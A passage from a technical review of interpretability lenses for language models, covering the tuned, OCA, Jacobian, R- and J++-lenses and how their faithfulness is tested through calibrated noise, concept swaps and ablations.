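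Here $\mathcal{M}_{>\ell}$ again means the model's layers after layer $\ell$. Drawing $Z$ with the covariance of real hidden states makes the noise vary most in the directions where the states vary most. Dividing $Z$ by its length separates the noise's direction, $V$, from its size, $cZ'$.

The test adds noise only at the last position, so the lens and the model receive the same change. The changes differed in the experiment by Belrose and colleagues, which removed a direction at every position.

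### Finding the right amount of noise

When the noise is small, a short calculation gives the value of $c$. If a small change $\delta$ is added to the hidden state, the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after is approximately

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F(h)\,\delta, \qquad F(h) = J^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J$$

The vector $p$ holds the model's output probabilities, and $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of each logit with respect to each number in the hidden state. There is no term linear in $\delta$ because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when $\delta$ is zero.

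Setting $\delta = cZ'V$ and using the fact that $Z'^2$ averages 1 gives

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{KL}] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\,\bar{s}, \qquad \bar{s} = \mathbb{E}\left[V^\top F(h)\,V\right]$$

The number $\bar{s}$ is the model's average sensitivity to noise at that layer. For a target of 0.2 nats, $c = \sqrt{0.4/\bar{s}}$.

Suppose the average sensitivity is 0.004 at one layer and 0.1 at another. The first layer needs $c = \sqrt{100} = 10$ and the second needs $c = \sqrt{4} = 2$. Using $c = 2$ at both layers would change the output by only 0.008 nats at the first layer. With $c = 10$ at both, the formula gives 5 nats at the second layer, which is far outside the range where the formula is accurate.

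Even at 0.2 nats, the formula gives only a first estimate of $c$. In the earlier example where the model gives "yes" a logit of $2u$ and $u$ is 1 or −1, the formula gives $c = 0.98$ for noise on $u$ alone, but the actual average divergence would be 0.22 nats. A researcher can measure the average divergence on a batch of texts and adjust $c$ until the average is close enough to the target.

The target applies only to the average, and individual draws vary a lot because $Z'$ does. If the model were equally sensitive in every direction, half the draws would change the output by less than 0.09 nats and one in twenty by more than about 0.77.

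### How Li and Janson compute the two scores

For a lens $f$, the magnitude correlation is

$$\text{corr}_\xi\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(\xi(h))\big)\right],\;\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{M}_{>\ell}(h)\,\|\,\mathcal{M}_{>\ell}(\xi(h))\big)\right]\Big)$$

Each perturbation $\xi$ has an average change in the lens's output and an average change in the model's output, both taken over all the texts. The score is the ordinary correlation between these two averages across perturbations.

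Averaging over texts first makes the score less noisy but can hide disagreements between the lens and the model. If one perturbation changed the lens's output only on French texts and the model's output only on English texts, the two average changes could still be equal.

The direction similarity is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\xi}\left[\text{sim}\big(f(\xi(h)) \ominus f(h),\;\; \mathcal{M}_{>\ell}(\xi(h)) \ominus \mathcal{M}_{>\ell}(h)\big)\right]$$

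where "sim" is the Aitchison similarity from the previous section. This score compares the lens and the model on each text separately before averaging, so it would detect the disagreement between French and English texts.

Magnitude correlation has another weakness when the size of the noise is random. A larger $Z'$ tends to change the outputs of both the lens and the model more, which creates a positive correlation even if the two are sensitive to completely different directions.

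The small-noise formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the sensitivities of the lens and the model vary independently from one direction to another, and that in both cases the standard deviation is a fraction $r$ of the mean. Using the fact that $Z'^4$ averages 3, the magnitude correlation is

$$\frac{2}{2 + 3r^2}$$

This is 0.73 with $r = 0.5$ and 0.99 with $r = 0.1$. Random noise in a space of 1,600 dimensions could easily have a low $r$, because each draw mixes many directions and the differences between them partly cancel out. A high magnitude correlation under random noise is therefore weak evidence that a lens is faithful. Either giving every draw the same size or dividing both changes by $Z'^2$ before computing the correlation would solve this problem.

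Direction similarity doesn't have this problem, because it ignores the size of the changes.

### What the noise can detect

Noise that follows the natural variation of the hidden states is more realistic than noise that is equally strong in every direction. But it is worse at separating features that normally occur together.

If $u$ and $v$ are equal on every text, for example, noise drawn from the covariance always changes them together, and the lens that reads $v$ instead of $u$ gets perfect scores. A causal test should catch this kind of lens, but a test with this noise can't.

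The noise test is better at detecting a lens that ignores something the model uses, like the lens in the previous section that read $u$ but not $t$. Noise also changes $t$, so the model's output will sometimes move one way while the lens's output moves the other way.

With only two possible tokens, the Aitchison similarity is 1 when both outputs move the same way and −1 when they move in opposite directions. If the changes in the two logits have a correlation of $\rho$, the average similarity is $(2/\pi)\arcsin\rho$. This gives the following scores:

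| Flaw in the lens | Direction similarity, noise drawn from the covariance | Direction similarity, equal noise in every direction |
|---|---|---|
| Reads $v$ instead of $u$; the two are always equal | 1.00 | 0 |
| Reads $v$ instead of $u$; their correlation is 0.9 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Ignores $t$, which varies as much as $u$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ignores $t$, which varies a twentieth as much as $u$ | 0.97 | 0.50 |

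The last row shows a nearly constant direction, which mean ablation also missed. Noise drawn from the covariance rarely changes $t$ by much, because $t$ varies little in the texts used to compute the covariance.

A few high-variance directions can also account for much of the noise. Suppose one of the 1,600 directions in GPT-2-XL has a variance of 900 and all the others have a variance of 1. That direction would account for about a quarter of the squared length of $V$ on average, and each of the others for about 0.05 percent. The "rogue dimensions" that Belrose and colleagues warned about could cause many random draws to test largely the same direction in this way.

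### Five perturbation families

Li and Janson repeated their comparison with five perturbation families. Two use noise drawn from the covariance, and the other three use a basis of 1,600 directions computed separately for each lens.

| Family | Direction | Change to the hidden state | Set to 0.2 nats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random perturbation | Drawn from the covariance | Adds $cZ'V$ | Yes |
| Basis-aligned perturbation | One basis direction, chosen at random | Adds $cZ'V$ | Yes |
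| Random projection | Drawn from the covariance | Sets the amount of $V$ to its average | No |
| Basis-aligned projection | One basis direction, chosen at random | Sets the amount of $V$ to its average | No |
| Basis-aligned resampling | The top 100 basis directions together | Replaces that part of the state with the same part from another text | No |

The two projections are the same operation as mean ablation. Resampling works like the test in which Belrose and colleagues swapped ten directions, but it swaps a hundred directions.

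Only the first two families have a constant $c$ to adjust. In the other three, the size of the change depends on how much the hidden states vary along the chosen directions, and the effect on the output can be far from 0.2 nats. In the OmniLens tests by Pettyjohn and colleagues, for example, removing a lens's top directions had about a hundred times the effect of removing random ones. If a lens scores differently under a perturbation and a projection, the reason could be either the kind of change or its size.

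However, the projections produce more realistic hidden states. Basis-aligned perturbation uses the same $c$ for every basis direction, however little the hidden states vary along it. If the natural standard deviation along one direction is 0.1 and $c$ is 10, a typical draw will move the state by about a hundred standard deviations. A projection only sets the state's component along a direction to its average, which is close to the values the model normally produces.

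### Finding the basis

For the three basis-aligned families, Li and Janson wanted directions that matter to the lens, as in causal basis extraction. They replaced that method's slow search with a single matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition (SVD).

The tuned lens multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, here called $W$. Li and Janson take the SVD of $W\Sigma^{1/2}$, where $\Sigma^{1/2}$ converts vectors that vary equally in every direction into vectors that vary like real hidden states. This accounts for both how much $W$ stretches a direction and how much the hidden states vary along it. The SVD of $W$ alone would account only for the stretching, and a direction that $W$ stretches a lot can still have little effect if the hidden states hardly vary along it.

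For example, suppose the hidden states have a standard deviation of 3 along one direction and 1 along another, with no correlation between them. The lens leaves the first unchanged and doubles the second. The first direction ranks higher because it typically changes the lens's translated state by 3, while the second typically changes it by 2.

The SVD returns perpendicular directions, called the right singular vectors, in order of importance. These apply to the equalised vectors, so Li and Janson multiply them by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ to get directions in the hidden state.

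The OCA lens has no single matrix to decompose because it passes the hidden state through many MLPs. Li and Janson therefore trained a linear map to approximate the lens and used that map's matrix as $W$. The quality of the resulting basis depends on how good the approximation is, and it may be poor at early layers, where the lens has the most MLPs left to run.

The shortcut differs from causal basis extraction in two other ways. First, it ranks directions by how much they change the translated hidden state, without accounting for the unembedding matrix and the softmax, so a direction could rank highly even if it hardly affected any token's probability. Second, multiplying the directions by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ usually makes them non-orthogonal, so removing one also removes part of others.

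The exact order of the basis directions doesn't matter much for a test that picks them at random, but it matters more for resampling, which uses only the top hundred.

### Results on GPT-2-XL

The OCA lens outperformed the tuned lens at every layer, as mentioned in the previous section. That result came from basis-aligned projection on GPT-2-XL, which Li and Janson treat as the main test. They found the same advantage with the other four families.

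The two random families are the most useful for comparing the lenses, because only they test both lenses on the same changes. The OCA lens still performed better.

The weakness of magnitude correlation doesn't explain the result either. The projections have no random $Z'$ to create a false correlation, and the OCA lens also had the higher direction similarity.

A more likely explanation is that the OCA lens contains much of the model. When noise enters the last position, the model and the OCA lens both pass it through the same remaining MLPs. They can respond differently only because the OCA lens holds attention fixed. In the model, noise can change which earlier tokens the last position attends to and the information it reads from its own position. The tuned lens approximates all of this with one matrix, so it can't reproduce a nonlinear response.

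The OCA lens's advantage is still real, because a lens that computes its prediction in the same way as the model is faithful in the sense the test is meant to measure. But that similarity makes the comparison an easy one for the test. The result doesn't show whether calibrated noise could distinguish two lenses of the same design, such as two tuned lenses that read different but correlated features.

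It is also unclear how much the trained constants contribute. Li and Janson built versions of the lens that replaced later attention with its average or with values from other texts, but compared them only on prediction loss. If the version with averages were nearly as faithful as the OCA lens, most of its advantage would come from keeping the MLPs.

The tuned lens's faithfulness scores might also be too low if it was not trained as well as it could have been, which its loss at the last layer may suggest. Repeating the test with a tuned lens trained exactly as Belrose and colleagues recommend would settle this.

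Agreement across the five families is weaker evidence than agreement across five independent experiments, because all five families used the same two lenses on the same model. Three also used the same method to find a basis, and the other two drew their directions from the same covariance matrix.

### Later use

No later study appears to have used the calibrated noise test, even though Li and Janson released their code and ran every experiment in the paper on a single GPU.

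In their OmniLens tests, Pettyjohn and colleagues used random directions only as a control. They drew these directions uniformly from the whole space, ignoring the covariance of the hidden states, and removed them without adjusting for the size of the effect. Their rank correlations did not separate the lenses on the LLaMA model. Calibrated noise would be a natural next test there, because all the lenses would be tested on the same changes and the model's output would change enough to compare them.

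## Testing a lens by intervening on named concepts

The noise test gives a lens one overall score and doesn't show which concepts the lens reads well or badly. Gurnee and colleagues test concepts one at a time. If their lens shows "spider" while a model processes a question about the animal that spins webs, they swap "spider" for "ant" inside the model and see whether the model answers as if the question were about ants.

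They also build the Jacobian lens from the model's own responses, by recording how its output changes, on average, when the hidden state changes slightly.

In the two-number example, training can't distinguish a lens that reads $u$ from one that reads $v$, but a derivative can, because a small increase in $u$ raises the logit of "yes" and a small increase in $v$ doesn't change it. Derivatives also detect $t$, the direction that the model uses but that hardly varies on ordinary text, since the model's sensitivity to $t$ doesn't depend on how often $t$ changes.

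### The averaged Jacobian

Suppose we add a small change $\delta$ to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The remaining layers carry the change forward, and attention can spread it to later positions. At any position $t'$ from $t$ onwards, the final hidden state changes by approximately

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx G_{t,t'}\,\delta, \qquad G_{t,t'} = \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

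The matrix of derivatives $G_{t,t'}$ is a Jacobian. The one in the previous section ended at the logits, and this one ends a step earlier, at the final hidden state. It varies with the prompt and with the two positions, so Gurnee and colleagues average it:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;t\le t'}\big[G_{t,t'}(x)\big]$$

The average runs over starting positions $t$, positions $t'$ from there to the end of the text, and a thousand prompts $x$ similar to the text that models train on. The result is one square matrix per layer. The lens uses it in place of all the remaining layers:

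$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers but diverge in earlier ones, where the model may represent a concept in different coordinates from those it uses in the final layer.

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$, which Gurnee and colleagues call a lens vector, belongs to one vocabulary token. Apart from the rescaling step, a token's score is the dot product of its lens vector with the hidden state. The same vector is also the direction for editing the concept that the token names.

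*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports that building the lens takes one forward pass per prompt, plus one backward pass for each dimension of the hidden state. A researcher has to do this only once per model, and each reading afterwards takes a single matrix multiplication.

The same paper notes that the released code sums over the later positions instead of averaging and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because their hidden states have unusual statistics. If all the prompts have the same length and every pair of positions counts equally, summing only multiplies $J_\ell$ by a constant, which the rescaling step cancels.

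### What averaging gains and loses

With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening "spider" in the hidden state should make the model more likely to write "8". A lens built from this prompt's Jacobian alone would therefore tend to translate "spider" as "8". Across a thousand unrelated texts, few of which ask about legs, the more consistent effect of strengthening "spider" is to make the model more likely to write "spider" at some point. Averaging the Jacobians across these texts keeps that general tendency and cancels much of what is specific to one prompt.

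There is also a statistical argument for using the average Jacobian. Suppose $\delta$ is small random noise, equally strong in every direction and independent of the text. If we use $M\delta$ to predict the resulting change in the final hidden state, with the same matrix $M$ for every text, the average Jacobian is the choice of $M$ that minimizes mean squared error.

The remaining error is the variation of the individual Jacobians around their average, which can be large. If strengthening a feature raises the logit of "yes" by 2 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, as might happen with negation, the average is zero and the lens shows no effect. If the feature instead raises the logit by 10 on one prompt in ten and has no effect on the rest, the average is 1, so the lens shows a nonexistent effect on nine prompts in ten and understates the real effect tenfold on the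 other.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds considerable variation between pairs of positions. A small share of the pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' energy, a measure of their size. The paper treats the other pairs as noise in the average and proposes keeping only those with the most energy.

The derivation also doesn't justify multiplying the whole hidden state by $J_\ell$, as the lens does, because it only covers small changes. Even if the later layers were perfectly linear apart from a constant, so that $h_{\text{final}} = J_\ell h_\ell + b$, the lens would leave out $b$. It would respond correctly to every change but still predict the wrong probabilities, like the lens with a logit of $2u + 3$ in the first section. A poor KL score is therefore only a weak objection to a Jacobian lens.

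### Swapping one concept for another

To exchange a source concept $s$ for a target concept $t$, Gurnee and colleagues put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and compute

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the amount of each vector in the hidden state, accounting for any overlap between the two vectors. The function $\sigma$ swaps these amounts. The part of the hidden state orthogonal to both vectors doesn't change.

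For example, let the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" be $v_s = (1, 0)$ and $v_t = (0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose the hidden state is $4v_s + v_t = (4.6, 0.8)$. Swapping the two coefficients gives $v_s + 4v_t = (3.4, 3.2)$. The hidden state's dot product with $v_s$ falls from 4.6 to 3.4, and its dot product with $v_t$ rises from 3.4 to 4.6.

The swap changes the lens's reading by design, so the experiment tests only whether the model's answer changes accordingly. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the swap changed the answer about the animal that spins webs from "8" to "6". Neither the prompt nor the output contained the word "spider".

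Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, whose answers depend on a fact that the question implies but doesn't state. They chose each replacement at random from the same category and counted a swap as successful if the answer matching the replacement became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded on 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and on 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

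These swaps might have worked because the vector for "spider" overlapped with the vector for "8", in which case swapping the animals would also have swapped part of the answer. To check, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. The animal swap took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the animal to compute the answer.

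Another check started from concept vectors made without the lens. For each unstated fact, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states from prompts that implied it in different ways, and subtracted the average for all the facts. They then split this vector in two. One part was the best approximation they could build from 25 lens vectors, and it held roughly 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance. The other part was the remainder. They ran swaps with each on 90 two-hop questions:

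| What they swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The concepts' own lens vectors | 60% |
| The part built from 25 lens vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The last row means that most of the remainder's effect came from later layers writing the concept back into the lens directions. This is good evidence against a flaw like reading $v$ instead of $u$. Most of the averaged vector correlates with the concept but has little effect on the answer by itself, and the lens vectors pick out the small part that does affect the answer.

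### When the model doesn't follow the lens

Swaps often fail. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to several questions about one thing. For example, replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. They tried 192 swaps covering countries, months, animals and number words, and 76 succeeded. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes to 101.

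The interventions worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues give two possible explanations for the number words. Either the model works with small numbers somewhere that the lens doesn't reach, or the lens vectors for number words don't match the directions the model uses for numbers. Only the second would be an error in the vectors, but either would mislead a researcher who relied on the lens to follow the model's arithmetic.

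An experiment with languages shows the weakness of an average response more directly. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states on the accompanying question.

| Task | Did the model's answer follow the swap? |
|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Yes, it answered "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes, it changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
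| Continue the passage | No, it carried on in fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | No, it still noticed an inserted French sentence |

Across eight passages, the lens showed the language's name about equally often in all four tasks. But the model used that part of the hidden state only in the first two.

The lens fails on the other two tasks by the first section's definition of faithfulness, because its reading changes but the model's output doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues instead say that the lens shows what the model is disposed to say if the occasion arises, and that continuing a text is automatic processing that doesn't need such concepts.

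This is a reasonable account of the Spanish passage, but it makes the lens harder to refute. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that, as a working definition, a task could be called "automatic" if it doesn't depend on the lens directions. Under that definition, a failed swap would never count against the lens, because the failure itself would classify the task as automatic. The account would be easier to test if researchers decided which tasks were automatic before running any swaps.

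### Removing the lens's top concepts

As mentioned earlier, swaps have the drawback that a researcher has to think of the concept first. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this in an ablation experiment by using the lens to choose the concepts automatically. At each token position, over a band of layers, they found the ten most active lens vectors and removed the hidden state's component along each one. They exempted the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop the model from writing its answer.

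Sonnet 4.5 normally gets almost all of the two-hop questions right, but its accuracy dropped to near zero when the ablation covered the widest band of layers. The ablation had much less effect on most next-token predictions in ordinary text.

Gurnee and colleagues also ran the ablation on fourteen tasks. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given passage, but it fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, analogies and summaries. The model lost less of its ability to solve math word problems when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately.

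Gurnee and colleagues also removed random directions, but this is a weak control for the reasons given in the section on causal basis extraction. The contrast between tasks is more useful. If removing the top ten lens vectors did general damage to the hidden state, the multiple-choice scores should have fallen too. Two-hop questions may still just be more fragile than multiple-choice ones. Removing ten equally large components that the lens ranks low would help to rule that out.

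### How the R-lens changes the backward pass

In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the Jacobian lens mostly shows unrelated tokens. Either those layers hold nothing that corresponds to words, or errors build up as the derivatives pass back through many layers. The R-lens, introduced in August 2026, is based on the assumption that these errors are at least part of the problem.

The R-lens uses the same formula and averaging as the Jacobian lens, but three rules replace some of the derivatives in the backward pass. The rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs, and they don't change the model's predictions.

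1. **Normalisation.** A model repeatedly divides its hidden state by a measure of the state's length. Doubling the state doubles that length too, so the result doesn't change, and the true derivative along the state's own direction is zero. The R-lens treats the length as a constant, which keeps this direction from vanishing.
2. **Activation function.** Many MLPs use the function $z\,s(z)$, where $s$ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The R-lens treats $s(z)$ as a constant and uses it as the slope. At $z = 2$, the true slope is 1.09 and the R-lens uses 0.88. At $z = -2$, the true slope is −0.09 and the R-lens uses 0.12, so even the sign can differ.
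3. **Products.** These MLPs also multiply two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that both depend on the hidden state. Ordinary derivatives credit the full product to each of them, which counts it twice. The R-lens gives half to each.

The R-lens uses the ordinary derivatives for attention. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs, it also holds the choice of MLPs fixed.

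Under all three rules, multiplying the replacement slope by the input gives exactly the output of that step. At $z = 2$, for instance, 0.88 × 2 is 1.76, the value of the function, while the true slope would give 2.18. The R-lens therefore describes how the current values add up to the result, while the Jacobian lens describes the effect of a small change. This weakens the original argument for deriving a lens from the model's response, because the R-lens no longer uses the model's true response to a small change. The R-lens needs support from experiments instead.

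### The R-lens ablation test

The R-lens's developers compared three lenses on 30 two-hop questions. For each question, they took the lens vector for the unstated fact and removed that direction from the hidden states at the second-to-last token of the prompt. They did this once for the first half of the layers and once for all the layers. The model answered each question eight times before the ablation and eight times after, and another language model graded the answers.

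On nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian lens or logit lens direction. The exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the ablation covered only the first half of the layers. The difference was clearest on the largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

This is one of the few experiments to intervene with several lenses on the same questions, but it is small. It has only 30 questions, and repeating each one eight times doesn't add independent questions. The standard error of an accuracy near 50 percent can therefore be as high as 9 percentage points. The direction of the result across so many models is more convincing than the size of the gap on any one of them.

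A larger loss of accuracy may mean that the R-lens direction is closer to the one the model uses for the concept. It may also occur because the hidden state has a larger component along the R-lens direction, so removing that component is a bigger edit and does more damage overall. Comparing edits of equal size, and checking that the model can still answer questions about other facts, would distinguish these explanations.

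The kind of edit may also favour the R-lens. Its replacement slopes are exact when an input drops to zero, because the functions involved are zero there. An ablation removes only one direction, so the slopes aren't exact for it, but it is closer to zeroing the input than to nudging it slightly. A test with small nudges might favour the Jacobian lens.

Researchers can run such a test because the public collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes matching pairs of the two lenses for eight models.

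### The J++-lens

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, start from the same complaint as *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. The Jacobian lens gives every starting position equal weight, and some positions have very noisy derivatives. Their J++-lens sorts each layer's hidden states into clusters of similar states and averages the Jacobians in each cluster separately. It then combines them:

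$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{E} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* explains that there are eight clusters per layer ($E = 8$). If each weight $w_{\ell,i}$ were the cluster's share of all positions, the sum would be the ordinary average. Instead, Ayonrinde and Lindsey learn the weights from questions with a known intermediate step, such as one that asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. They choose the weights that make the intermediate step, here "heart", easiest to read. In practice, this mostly discards the clusters that produce poor readings.

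The J++-lens also adopts the R-lens's backward pass and filters out tokens that appear where they shouldn't. It is still a single matrix per layer, so it can replace a Jacobian lens without other changes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it shows intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

This lens is partly a probe because its weights are learned. It has only eight adjustable numbers per layer, far too few to memorise many answers, but their training rewards readings that a researcher expects to see. Some weights can be negative, and a matrix with one cluster's response subtracted isn't the model's average response to anything. The weights are also trained to improve readings on questions of this sort. Swaps and ablations would be a more independent test, because the training doesn't reward an effect on the model's answers.

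### Lenses compared with probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also use editing to compare lenses with different kinds of tools. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared the logit lens and the tuned lens with linear probes and sparse autoencoders in this way, on four models with up to 8 billion parameters.

They had to turn an edited reading back into a hidden state. For the two lenses, they raised the chosen token's score at least until it was the highest, then used a pseudoinverse to find a hidden state that would give those scores. For sparse autoencoders, they used the autoencoder's own decoder. For probes, they added the probe's weight vector to the hidden state.

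The test used ten simple topics, including chess, coffee, snow and yoga, and 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" An edit succeeded if the topic's word or phrase appeared in the next 30 tokens. A language model rated how coherent the text was, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.71 and 0.94.

Bhalla and colleagues compared edits of equal strength by plotting success against the length of the change divided by the length of the original hidden state. The two lenses generally had the highest success at every strength. The only method with comparable success was a supervised dictionary of labelled directions, which was available for just one of the models. When the text's coherence stayed within one point of normal, the logit lens succeeded about 50 percent of the time and the tuned lens about 60 percent. Asking the model to discuss the topic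 gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the edits.

The probes identified every topic with 100 percent accuracy, but edits made with them had to be much larger to have a similar effect. Bhalla and colleagues think the probes had learned features that merely accompanied the topics in the training data, a failure that Kumar and colleagues proved possible. Bhalla and colleagues blame the poor results of sparse autoencoders mainly on bad labels. For example, one feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes responded to beans.

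In this comparison, the logit and tuned lenses steered the models better than most of the alternatives. This contradicts a common view of these older lenses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes them as mainly tools for reading hidden states and calls Jacobian lens vectors useful for intervention.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the task suited these lenses. Raising the score of "yoga" under the logit lens means adding something close to the direction that the unembedding matrix converts into the word "yoga". Layers add to the residual stream, so much of that change can reach the end of the model and come out as the word, even if no layer in between uses it to represent yoga. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the model had to produce "6", an ant's number of legs, and later layers could do that only by using the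 new animal. That result is much better evidence of what the model does with the concept.

### Whether a successful edit shows that the lens reads correctly

Success at steering a model doesn't guarantee success at reading it, or the reverse. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the model uses only $x$. A lens reads the direction (0.8, 0.6), so its score is $0.8x + 0.6y$. Adding that direction to the hidden state raises $x$, and the model responds as expected. But if the standard deviation of $y$ on ordinary text is ten times that of $x$, about 98 percent of the variance in the lens's score there comes from $y$, which the model ignores.

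In the comparison by Bhalla and colleagues, edits made with sparse autoencoders were nearly at right angles to those made with the lenses on the same topics, even where both succeeded. If the model has a single direction for yoga, at most one of the two edits can be close to it, so a successful edit does not prove that the lens has found that direction.

Failed edits are ambiguous too. Suppose a lens vector has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the direction the model uses for a concept. Removing the lens vector removes only 49 percent of the concept, because the fraction removed is the square of the similarity. The model may still have enough left to answer correctly, even though the lens's score could be quite a good guide to whether the concept is present.

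The experiments by Gurnee and colleagues answer part of this objection. A swap exchanges amounts already in the hidden state, so it is less likely than an arbitrary push to create a state the model would never produce. The ablations show that the model depends on something in the directions the lens reads, not just that it responds when someone adds to them.

They also measured how closely the hidden state aligned with a concept's lens vector before any intervention, and found that this predicted whether swapping the concept would work. There would be no obvious reason for this link if the lens readings were unrelated to what the model used.

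But part of the link follows from the arithmetic of the swap. The swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts in the hidden state, so the size of the edit depends on the difference between those amounts. If the state contains little of either concept, the swap barely changes it and is likely to fail whether or not the lens is right. Doubling the strength of the edit gave a net gain of 25 successes, compared with 116 failures at the original strength, which fits this explanation. Repeating the experiment with every edit set to the same size would show how much of the link remains.

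None of these experiments measures how often the lens lists a concept that is absent from the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the unstated fact appeared in the lens before swapping it, so a lens that listed the right concept among nine irrelevant ones could have done just as well. Researchers could estimate the rate of false readings by drawing tokens at random from the top of the lens's list, writing for each one a question whose answer should depend on that concept, and counting how many of the swaps work.

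## How the choice of perturbation can change the ranking

Changing the perturbation can reverse the ranking of two lenses on the same model, because a lens usually matches the model better along some directions than others, and every perturbation family perturbs some directions more than others.

For small perturbations, a short formula shows how the choice of perturbation can change the ranking. In recent experiments on a real model, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens also switched places in the ranking, although these experiments changed more than the shape of the perturbation.

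### A formula for small noise

Suppose we add small random noise $\delta$, with mean zero and covariance matrix $C$, to a hidden state. The lens's output changes by approximately $A\delta$ and the model's output by approximately $B\delta$, where $A$ and $B$ are the Jacobians of the two outputs. We can define $A$ and $B$ to include the centring and token weights of the Aitchison inner product, so that half the squared length of $B\delta$ is approximately the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the noise.

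To measure how well the two changes agree over many draws, we can average their dot product and divide by their typical lengths:

$$\text{agreement}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(A\delta)^\top(B\delta)\right]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|A\delta\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|B\delta\|^2}} = \frac{\text{tr}(ACB^\top)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(ACA^\top)\;\text{tr}(BCB^\top)}}$$

The trace, written tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second form follows because the dot product equals the trace of $A\delta\delta^\top B^\top$, and $\delta\delta^\top$ averages to $C$. If $A$ and $B$ differ from text to text, each trace becomes an average over texts.

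An output-change budget of 0.2 nats sets $\text{tr}(BCB^\top)$ to 0.4. A researcher can multiply almost any $C$ by a constant to reach that value, and the constant cancels out of the agreement. The budget therefore fixes the size of the noise but not its shape, which for GPT-2-XL depends on the relative values of the 1,280,800 independent entries in $C$.

### A reversal with two directions

Suppose the hidden state has two directions and the change in the model's output equals the noise in both, so $B$ is the identity matrix. Lens P reads only the first direction and lens Q only the second. If the noise variance is 9 in the first direction and 1 in the second, P scores 9/√(9 × 10), or 0.95, and Q scores 1/√(1 × 10), or 0.32.

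| Noise variances | Pooled agreement, P | Pooled agreement, Q | Average cosine, P | Average cosine, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 and 9 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

The variances add up to 10 in every row, so the total change in the model's output is the same. Multiplying them all by 0.04 would bring each row to 0.2 nats without changing any of the scores.

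The last two columns use normally distributed noise and average the cosine similarities of individual draws. This counts every draw equally, so the results differ from the pooled scores, which give large changes more weight. The direction similarity used by Li and Janson also averages cosines, so the formula doesn't predict its exact value. But the order of the lenses reverses with both methods. It also reverses for magnitude correlation, where P's score goes from 0.99 to 0.71 to 0.11.

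Both rankings are valid. If the hidden states naturally have variances of 9 and 1 along the two directions, P captures 90 percent of the variation in the model's output on ordinary text, so it is the better lens for following ordinary predictions. Q is better for finding a rare event that shows up only in the second direction.

### Whether each lens should have its own basis

If we test P only on the first direction and Q only on the second, both score a perfect 1. Belrose and colleagues did a less extreme version of this when they tested the tuned lens and the logit lens each on its own top ten directions.

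Whether the tie is fair depends on what the researcher wants to know. It is a reasonable result for someone deciding whether to trust what a lens displays, because neither P nor Q shows a change that doesn't also occur in the model. Belrose and colleagues designed their test around this concern. But the tie is misleading for someone choosing the lens that follows the model more closely, since each lens misses every change along the other's direction, and one of those directions may matter far more than the other.

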